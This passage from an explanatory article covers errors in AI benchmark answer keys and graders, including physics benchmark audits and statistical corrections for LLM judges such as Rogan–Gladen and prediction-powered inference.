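where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The cardiologists have a kappa of (0.94 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or about 0.54. If each of them had found fibrillation in half the recordings, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 94% would give a kappa of 0.88. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

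Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. The lexicographers in Philippov and colleagues' study had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.537 on the hard items, which is modest for professionals. Neither version can detect an error that the raters share, so two cardiologists who learned the same wrong rule could have a kappa of 1.

### Mistakes and disagreements

Low agreement can mean that some raters were careless, or that the question has no single right answer. Rechecking settles cases of carelessness. One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. The answer key gives −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The key's algebra is correct until the last line, which should give 2 − √2.

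Rechecking doesn't help with one ambiguous question in CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. The question asks for the energy of a magnetic system but doesn't specify which of two common notations it uses. The same numbers give energies that differ by a factor of four depending on the notation, so two competent physicists could give different answers and both be right.

Word senses are a harder case because the categories themselves are flawed. WordNet, the dictionary behind the benchmark, splits some meanings so finely that lexicographers can't reproduce the distinctions. When Philippov and colleagues merged related senses, the lexicographers agreed more often and the models' accuracy rose.

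Benchmark makers should correct mistaken labels. When competent people disagree about a question, the makers should reword it or accept more answers, and if neither works, drop it or publish how the votes split. Many benchmarks instead keep only the most popular answer. VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, has ten human answers to each question, and Guo found that for 19% of questions, fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer. A model marked wrong on such a question may have given the same answer as some of the other people.

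### The arithmetic of wrong keys

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the reference answers to 50 of them are wrong. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly gets 570 of the other 950 right and 380 wrong. On the 50 with wrong reference answers, it gets 30 right and 20 wrong, but the grader marks all 50 as wrong. The model therefore has 430 marked failures, and 30 of them (7%) are correct answers rejected because the reference answer was wrong.

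A model that is right 98% of the time fails only 19 of the sound questions. It also gives 49 correct answers that the grader rejects, plus one real mistake on a question with a wrong key. That makes 69 marked failures, and the key caused 49 of them, or 71%. In general, if a share e of the keys is wrong and the model is right with probability a, the share of marked failures that the key causes is

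$$\frac{ea}{1-a+ea}$$

If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong and a model answers 95% of the questions correctly, about half of the model's apparent failures will be due to wrong reference answers. For a more accurate model, most of them will be, so studying them will mostly reveal errors in the benchmark rather than weaknesses in the model.

The formula assumes that wrong reference answers are as common on hard questions as on easy ones, and that a model never matches one by accident. Under those assumptions, a model that hasn't seen the reference answers can score at most 95% on this benchmark. A model that scores 97% must have matched at least 20 wrong reference answers, which is a reason to ask whether the answers were in its training data.

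### The physics audit

Physicists who use frontier models report that the models are good at physics, but published scores on physics benchmarks were low. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated the discrepancy. They ran GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, on four benchmarks and collected the 250 questions on which the original graders had rejected every attempt. Physics PhD students then decided whether the model was wrong, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the benchmark's answer key or question was faulty. The scores in the table are averages over four attempts in separate runs.

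| Benchmark | Questions | Rejected | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

The reviewers blamed the model for only 12 of the 250 rejections. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron was in flight without giving a distance or a speed. The model replied that the time couldn't be determined, but the answer key gives 33 nanoseconds. On PHYBench, the grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

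The verdicts are less certain than the table suggests. Pairs of students reviewed 196 of the questions and chose the same cause for 71% of them. If they chose each of the three causes about as often as it appears in the final verdicts, kappa is roughly 0.46. But most disagreements were between blaming the benchmark and blaming the grader, and the pairs agreed 89% of the time on whether the model was at fault.

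The "after" scores cover only the questions that Ansari and colleagues kept. For Humanity's Last Exam, they dropped the 86 questions that reviewers judged faulty and kept 116. The rise from 47.3% to 78.7% is weak evidence on its own that the dropped questions were faulty, because the model had repeatedly been marked wrong on all 86. Dropping any 86 questions on which a model scores zero would raise a score of 47.3% on 202 questions to 82% on the remaining 116. The reviewers' judgement is stronger evidence. Ansari and colleagues add that the model often solved the dropped questions correctly.

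Their audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and liquids, avoids most of this difficulty. Specialists checked every question, including those the model had got right, and found faults in 30, of which they repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grader and nearly the same questions, the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The repairs added missing assumptions, which may have made some questions a little easier, but the specialists tried to add only what was needed for a unique answer.

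### Tests made of failures

Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models failed. This kind of filtering also collects questions with wrong answer keys, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong, however easy the question. Guo measured this effect on ImageNet, where the relabelling shows which labels are wrong. 66 classifiers all failed on 1,892 of the 50,000 validation images, and 61% of those 1,892 have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the validation images.

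The relation between these figures is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where π is the share of wrong labels at the start, f is the share of all images that survive the screening, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. Here f is 3.8%, which makes c about a fifth. Only about one in sixty of the correctly labelled images survived. Adding more classifiers removes correctly labelled images faster than wrongly labelled ones, so a stricter screen gives a dirtier test. Just 11% of the survivors were what a benchmark maker hopes for, a correctly labelled picture of a single object that no classifier could name.

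The ImageNet-Hard benchmark was built this way. It consists of images that one model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, except for 2,280 that were removed because their labels were debatable. About half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet, and 32% of those images still have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out the clear pictures of single objects. In a sample that one annotator labelled without seeing any model's answer, 10% of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. Selecting images that a model gets wrong seems to do little harm to label accuracy if people then check the selected images.

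### Finding wrong keys from the pattern of answers

Rechecking every question by hand is slow, so researchers look for signs that a key is wrong, such as good models all giving the same answer when the key has another. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same option and the key listed another. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose a different option from the models.

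A key is therefore nearly always worth checking when all twelve models' answers differ from it, but this test finds only some of the errors. An earlier expert review had already corrected the keys to 85 of the questions, and all twelve models' answers differed from the original key on only 34 of those.

Item response theory can also use questions on which the models are divided. Psychologists developed it for human exams, to estimate people's abilities and the properties of each question together. In the version that Land and Bikel use, the probability that a model gives the answer in the key is

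$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The floor c is the success rate of very weak models, about 25% when guessing among four options. The ceiling d is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model. For a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, strong models find the true answer and so match the key less often than weak ones do, and the curve falls as ability rises.

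Land and Bikel look for falling curves as follows:

1. Record whether each of 114 models matches the key on each of 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks.
2. Estimate the models' abilities using only questions that behave normally, meaning that models which do well elsewhere are more likely to match the key. This keeps suspect keys from distorting the abilities.
3. With the abilities fixed, fit each question's curve twice, once with the ceiling set to 1 and once with it set to 0.
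4. Rank the questions by how much better the second curve fits.

Suppose ten models answer a question, and three of the five weaker ones match the key but none of the five stronger ones do. With the ceiling at 1, the curve can't fall, so the best fit is flat at 30%, with an average log penalty of 0.61. With the ceiling at 0, the curve can fall from 60% for the weaker models to almost 0% for the stronger ones, which lowers the penalty to 0.34. The question's score is the difference, 0.27, and a positive score is a warning that the key may be wrong.

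Of the 200 questions with the highest scores, 95% had wrong labels. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%. Both figures need some caution, because Land and Bikel didn't have experts check all these labels. They used verdicts from several strong models, which GPT-5.4 combined into one. Strong models therefore helped both to flag the questions and to confirm the flags, so if they shared a mistake, a correct label could be counted as wrong. The scoring method also leaves out questions on which all the general-purpose models give the same answer, since these provide no curve to fit. Yue and Vance's method covers those cases.

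The ranking can also help identify suspicious models. Most reward models (models that score responses, usually to train other models) agreed with the flagged wrong labels about 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 agreed 78% of the time. Its training data may have included these labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

### When corrections change the ranking

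Removing bad questions can change every model's score without changing their order. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared twelve models on 3,076 medical questions, mostly from licensing and entrance exams. All twelve missed 107 of the questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked the answer keys for the 107 questions and for another 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. It flagged 125 keys as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Removing those questions left the order of the twelve models unchanged.

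Removing 65 of the 125 questions could not change the models' order, because no model had earned a point on them and so every score is multiplied by the same factor, 3,076/3,011. Removing the other 60 could change the order, but the twelve models' scores, which ranged from about 65% to 88%, were too widely spread for those questions to change it much. The leading models were closer together, but their order was already uncertain.

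In other cases the order does change. GSM8K has an error rate of up to 5%, according to Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs*, and correcting it moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second. Strong models get nearly all of these school problems right, so a few bad questions can outweigh the real differences between them. In the 1,000-question example, a model that answers 931 of the sound questions correctly and never matches a wrong key scores 931. A slightly worse model that answers 925 correctly but matches ten wrong keys scores 935 and ranks higher.

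Someone choosing between a strong and a weak model can therefore mostly ignore errors in the answer key, but they matter for estimating how often a model will be wrong or deciding which of two leading models is better.

### Auditing only the failures

Most of these audits recheck only the answers that a grader rejected, which saves work but biases the result. A wrong key can also cause a wrong answer to be marked correct, and rechecking only failures won't find that error. Guo's corrections to ImageNet-Hard show how large the bias can be. Guo first accepted both the original label and any class that the annotators had found in the picture. Like an audit of failures, this can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse. The best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%.

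Guo then counted an answer as correct only if it named a class that was in the picture, and left out images that showed none of the known classes. The same model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Of the answers previously marked wrong, 26% were now right, but 13% of those previously marked right were now wrong because they named things that weren't in the picture.

In the physics audit, nobody rechecked the 252 questions that the graders had accepted on the first four benchmarks, so some of the corrected scores may be too high. Choosing which questions to audit by one model's failures also favours that model. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam grew from 0.3 points before the audit to 3.0 after it. Some of that increase may be real, but the audit had removed questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed and kept faulty ones that only Fable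 5 failed.

A small audit can also miss wrong reference answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of several statistics exams in which researchers reviewed a reference answer only if at most one model had matched it. They found wrong reference answers for two of 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam, but they couldn't have found any that two or more models had matched.

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the successes too. Nananukul and Kejriwal included 60 questions that every model had answered correctly, and their AI auditor flagged none. That is reassuring, although finding no errors in a sample of 60 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%.

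### Letting models correct the key

Models are good at spotting wrong keys, but letting them make the corrections can add more errors than it removes. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and a model that is right 95% of the time replaces every key it disagrees with. Now 5% of the keys are wrong, the model scores 100%, and a better model loses points wherever it disagrees with the first model.

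A model can also be confidently wrong about what counts as an error. In November 2026, a widely shared post reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports the assessment of Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist who looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first claim concerned a paper that described its simulated galaxies as matching observations. Torrey thought that wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so he did not consider it an error. The AI's correction relied on a single calibration method that specialists generally avoid using alone.

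Models also miss many errors. Guo had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, look for wrong labels and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On images that classifiers had failed on, they found 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of their objections were right. On randomly chosen images, they found 47%, and 68% of their objections were right. On ImageNet-A, they found one of the roughly 14 wrong labels that the human annotator identified.

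Adding more models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search company filings for certain conditions that lenders attach to loans. When all four found nothing, the filing did contain such a condition about one time in twenty. All 16 misses in the sample came from rules the models shared, such as which parts of the filing to read. Using a model from another developer may not help either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family shared just as many errors with the model it was meant to replace.

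Discussion between models can make them agree on wrong answers more often. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports an experiment on medical questions with Qwen3-32B, an open model. Consultation raised the share of questions with a unanimous answer from 67.6% to 94.2%, and the share with a unanimous wrong answer from 14.8% to 27.0%.

It is safer to use models to select questions for rechecking and have people decide the answers, preferably before they see the models' output. The specialists who reviewed CMT-Benchmark were told to outline their own approach before reading the answer key. The students who reviewed the other physics questions saw an AI-written assessment of each one, which may have influenced them. Philippov and colleagues publish the choices and reasons of all three lexicographers, so anyone who doubts a corrected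 label can check them.

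## Correcting for graders that make mistakes

In the physics audit, faulty grading caused 95 of the 250 rejections. Testers can correct a score for such errors without rechecking every verdict by hand, which would defeat the purpose of an automatic grader. If they know how often the grader accepts bad outputs and rejects good ones, they can estimate the true score from the reported one. The same correction works for human graders.

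### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan–Gladen correction

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. To measure them, testers compare the grader's verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same outputs. Suppose experts check a random sample of 200 outputs and find that 140 are good. If the grader accepts 133 of the 140 good outputs and rejects 42 of the 60 bad ones, its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 70%.

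The judge then grades another 1,000 outputs from the same system and passes 74% of them. Some of these are good outputs that it rightly accepted, and the others are bad ones that it failed to reject. If θ is the true share of good outputs, the judge's pass rate p is

$$p = \theta\,\text{sens} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{spec})$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+\text{spec}-1}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1} = \frac{0.74+0.70-1}{0.95+0.70-1} = \frac{0.44}{0.65} \approx 0.68$$

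So about 677 of the 1,000 outputs are good. The judge accepted 643 of these and 97 of the 323 bad ones, for a total of 740. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

The judge in the example would pass 30% of outputs from a system that was always wrong and 95% from one that was always right. True accuracies from 0 to 100% therefore produce raw scores from 30% to 95%, so a real improvement of ten points raises the raw score by only 6.5 points. The raw score is too high for weak systems and too low for very strong ones.

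Running the judge several times doesn't reveal its error rates. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models each grade 996 short science answers three times. All three were very consistent, with reliability coefficients of at least 0.977 out of 1. But at the same pass mark, one model accepted 71% of the correct answers and another only 50%.

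The formula also fails if the judge misses everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge monitoring AI agents that handled customers' transactions flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the reported rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the judge's error rates are.

### How the correction widens the interval

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

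$$\frac{1}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+\frac{\theta^2\,\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0}\right]$$

where N is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad outputs that the experts also graded. The three terms in the brackets come from the pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity.

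In the example, the raw pass rate has a 95% margin of 2.7 percentage points, so its interval runs from 71% to 77% and excludes the corrected estimate of 68%. If the error rates were known exactly, dividing by 0.65 would widen the margin to 4.2 points. Including the uncertainty in the error rates widens it to 8.1 points, so the interval runs from about 60% to 76%. Much of the extra width comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 60 bad outputs and could easily be between 58% and 82%. Having the judge grade a million more outputs would reduce the margin only to 6.9 points.

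The experts' 200 grades alone give an estimate of 70%, with a margin of 6.4 points, which is more precise than the corrected score. Lee and colleagues show that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before this correction can give a more precise estimate than the experts' grades alone, even with unlimited judge grades. They tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini met the requirement.

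*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction in a study of AI and human reviews of scientific papers. A judge decided whether the items in each of 65,704 pairs, taken from different reviews, were similar. On a small set with known answers, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (97% specificity). A reported similarity rate of 10% would therefore be corrected to about 8%, and anything below 3.2% would be corrected to zero, because false alarms alone could explain it. To get the interval, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, drawing new papers and new error rates each time.

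### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the experts' grades only to measure the judge. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of them. The judge grades everything, experts grade a random sample, and testers add the average difference between the two to the judge's score:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{s}_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(s_j-\hat{s}_j)$$

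Here ŝ is the judge's grade and s is the expert's (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), and m is the number of outputs both graded. In the example, the judge passed 151 of the 200 outputs (75.5%) and the experts passed 140 (70%). The average difference is −5.5 points, so the estimate is 74 − 5.5 = 68.5%.

If the sample is random, this estimate is right on average no matter how bad the judge is. When the judge and the experts nearly always agree, most differences between their grades are zero, so a small sample is enough to measure the average difference precisely. When they often disagree, PPI can be less precise than using the experts' grades alone.

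A refined version, PPI++, avoids this problem by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar{s}_m + \lambda\,(\bar{\hat{s}}_N-\bar{\hat{s}}_m)$$

The formula starts from the experts' average and adjusts it if the judge's pass rate on the other outputs differs from its pass rate on the sample. With λ = 0 the judge has no effect on the estimate, and with λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. The best weight λ in the example is about 0.61, which gives 70 + 0.61 × (74 − 75.5) = 69.1%.

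| Method | Estimated share of good outputs | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 74.0% | 2.7 |
| Experts' 200 grades alone | 70.0% | 6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 67.7% | 8.1 |
| PPI | 68.5% | 5.6 |
| PPI++ | 69.1% | 4.9 |

The raw pass rate has the smallest margin because its margin leaves out the judge's bias. PPI also does better than Rogan–Gladen in general. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance in large samples.

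The number of expert labels needed depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that using the judge reduces this number by a fraction ρ². In the example ρ² is 0.48, so with plentiful judge grades, about 104 expert labels would be enough where 200 would be needed without the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

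Rogan–Gladen's one advantage is that it can reuse an old set of expert grades. Suppose the 200 outputs had come from an earlier system that was right only half the time. The judge would have passed 62.5% of them, 12.5 points too many. Subtracting 12.5 points from 74% gives 61.5%, well below the true 68%, while Rogan–Gladen still gives 68%. Reusing old grades works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems.

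### Why judges save few labels at the frontier

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much any such correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed. If the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model is right, then ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the experts', is at most one half. Even unlimited judge grades then improve the estimate no more than doubling the number of expert labels would. The theorem covers pass/fail grades from a random sample and every estimator that is right on average.

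Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and a judge accepts 97% of its good answers and rejects 55% of its bad ones. The judge agrees with the experts about 95% of the time, but it still makes about 51 mistakes, roughly as many as the model's 50. Measuring how often the judge is wrong is therefore as hard as measuring how often the model is wrong. Ordinary PPI is slightly worse here than using the experts alone, while PPI++ needs 24% fewer expert labels.

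A judge with the same overall agreement could do better by catching all 50 bad answers and wrongly rejecting 50 good ones. Half of its rejections would be false alarms, and experts would still have to find out that proportion. The saving would be 47%, close to the limit.

The limit matters most for the newest models, because the best available judge may be weaker than the model it grades. In tests by Dorner and colleagues on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

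Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it, for example when the judge has a reliable answer key. The judge may then make far fewer mistakes than the model, which raises the limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit becomes a factor of four.

### Error rates that differ between systems

A judge's error rates can differ from one system to another. Suppose a second system is also right 68% of the time but writes more persuasively, so the judge rejects only 50% of its bad outputs instead of 70%. The judge passes 80.5% of its outputs, against 74% for the first system. If testers correct both scores with the first system's error rates, the second system's score becomes 78%. The correction increases the second system's false lead from 6.5 points to 10.

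*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. It compares two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
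| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate expert grades | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from −49 to −19, although Gemma was actually ahead. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53, too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead three times too large.

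Fiedler recommends checking *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so any error in the numerator is divided by it. J is zero for a judge that accepts good and bad outputs equally often. In the 1,000-output example, J is 0.65, so a one-point error becomes about 1.5 points. In the biology test, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, which turns a one-point error into about 11 points. Testers who had calculated both values would have known not to use the same correction for both models. The check can miss problems, though. In the maths test, the two values were not clearly different, but the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen.

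A comparison between models can be wrong even when the judge has high agreement with experts. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so only a gap of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. Arawjo's simulations found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, false positives were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with little random error produces narrow intervals, which make even a small systematic bias look significant.

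### Preference for a model's own answers

One cause of unequal error rates is that judges may favour answers from their own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges ranked those same answers, by 1.22 positions on average. Because the comparison is between rankings of the same answer, a model that writes better answers would not produce this gap by quality alone. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly weakened the effect.

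This shows that judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but it doesn't show whose ranking was right, because the comparison is with other models rather than with doctors. A model may also prefer its own answer because it wrote the answer to the same standards it applies as a judge.

Other researchers question how much of this is self-preference. A judge that can't solve a hard question may prefer its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

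Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of written answers, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference then disappeared under blind grading. But judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as someone else's, whether or not the labels were true. Together, the two experiments suggest that much of the self-preference in blind tests is a preference for a familiar writing style. Hiding the names is still worthwhile, but it won't remove that preference for style.

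Testers can correct a judge's average bias towards a system without knowing what causes it. If experts grade a random sample of each system's outputs, testers can use prediction-powered inference (PPI) to measure that bias.

### Mistakes that models share

Using several judges from different companies can reduce self-preference, but they may still make the same mistakes, as the four models that searched company filings did. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave GPQA's 198 hard science questions to four models from different families (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5). On six questions, all four gave the same answer, which the grader marked wrong.

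Liu examined all six. Two were grading errors, such as rejecting "1, 2, and 4" because the key had "1, 2, 4". In the other four, the models had followed the same convention or made the same assumption:

- They gave an energy as 1,900 kJ per mole, where the key has 11.44 kJ per gram.
- They linked an absorption line in the spectrum of a distant object to the best-known hydrogen line, while the key names cold atomic gas between the stars.
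- They counted 2,500 revolutions of a particle in an accelerator by the same method, while the key has 3,536.
- They named the right chemical product but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

The energy question is a doubtful example because Liu describes the two answers as the same quantity in different units. Other questions may also have been graded incorrectly. By the study's grading, the panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of GPQA questions, which is surprisingly low for these models.

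All the models gave the same wrong answer on six questions. That is only 3% of the test, but the models rarely all agreed. When they did, their answer was marked right 77% of the time, which implies that they agreed on about 26 questions. If models like these served as judges, they would probably accept the same mistakes in another model's work.

Correlated errors also limit what a large panel can add. On average, the errors of models from different families had a correlation of 0.47 in Liu's tests, compared with 0.68 for repeated answers from one model. For k judges whose errors have correlation r, the equivalent number of independent judges is

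$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

When the correlation between judges' errors is r = 0.47, four judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and 32 are worth about 2.1. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes. Money is better spent on expert grades than on a 33rd judge.

### Keeping a judge anchored to expert grades

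A judge's error rates can change whenever the judge or the system it grades changes. Some developers train smaller models specially for judging, and Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ask how well such judges hold up as models change. Testers can keep any judge tied to expert opinion as follows:

1. Fix the judge's version and prompt, and give the experts the same grading instructions. Have the experts grade before they see the judge's verdicts.
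2. For every new system, have experts grade a random sample of its outputs, including some that the judge accepted. The judge's scores can help here, for example by dividing the outputs into high, middle and low scores and sampling from each. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple sample of this kind and adding further corrections only if they justify their cost.
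3. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with intervals. If J is low, or differs clearly between systems, don't share a correction between them.
4. Estimate each system's score with PPI++, weighting the results if some score groups were sampled more heavily, and publish the experts' own average beside it. If ρ² is below 0.2, use the experts' grades alone.
5. Before replacing the judge, run the new one on outputs that experts have already graded. This measures its error rates without new labels, but only for the systems that produced those outputs, so the newest system still needs a fresh sample.
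6. Read the cases where the judge and the experts disagree, and look for patterns such as a preference for long answers. A correction can fix the average score while individual verdicts stay wrong.

The number of expert grades determines how small a difference testers can detect. With 200 per system and a judge like the one in the example, the margin of error on the difference between two systems is about seven points. That many grades are enough to notice a badly inaccurate judge, but distinguishing two systems that are two points apart would take about twelve times as many.

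## What a benchmark score does and does not show

If a benchmark's answer key and grading contain no errors, a score of 400 out of 500 shows that the model passed 80% of those tasks. The score alone can't settle other questions people usually have, such as whether the model would do as well on similar tasks, whether it would pass the same ones again tomorrow, and whether it is good at programming.

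### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set that its makers could have used. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points and the margin is 3.5 points, so the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the margin would take 2,000 tasks.

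The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but they often aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled. Unrelated questions can also go right or wrong together because of how the tester runs them. Ali (2026) found this in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) or the same worked examples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of 3.5 points should be about 6 to 9.

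Now suppose a second model passes 420 of the same 500 tasks, or 84%. If the two scores were independent, the margin on the difference would be 4.8 points, so the second model's lead of four points could be luck. But both models took the same tasks and probably failed many of the same hard ones. Suppose that only the second model passes 50 of the tasks, only the first passes 30, and on the other 420 they do equally well. The standard error of the difference is then

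$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16-0.04^2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

where d is the share of tasks on which the models differ and Δ is the gap between their scores. The margin falls to 3.5 points, and the lead is now just large enough to count as evidence.

That example is typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Readers can therefore judge many published gaps between models without seeing the results for each question.

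Some of the noise comes from the models, which may answer the same question differently each time, and averaging over repeated runs reduces this part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must be about 11 points apart for the difference to be distinguishable from noise if the tester runs each once and ignores the pairing. With pairing and averaging, two to four points are enough. Repeated runs can't remove the error from having chosen these 164 problems instead of others.

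### Passing once and passing every time

Two models can both average 80% on a 500-task benchmark and behave very differently. One might pass the same 400 tasks on every run, so its users can learn what to trust it with. The other might have an 80% chance of passing each task, and so would pass all five of five attempts on only about a third of them.

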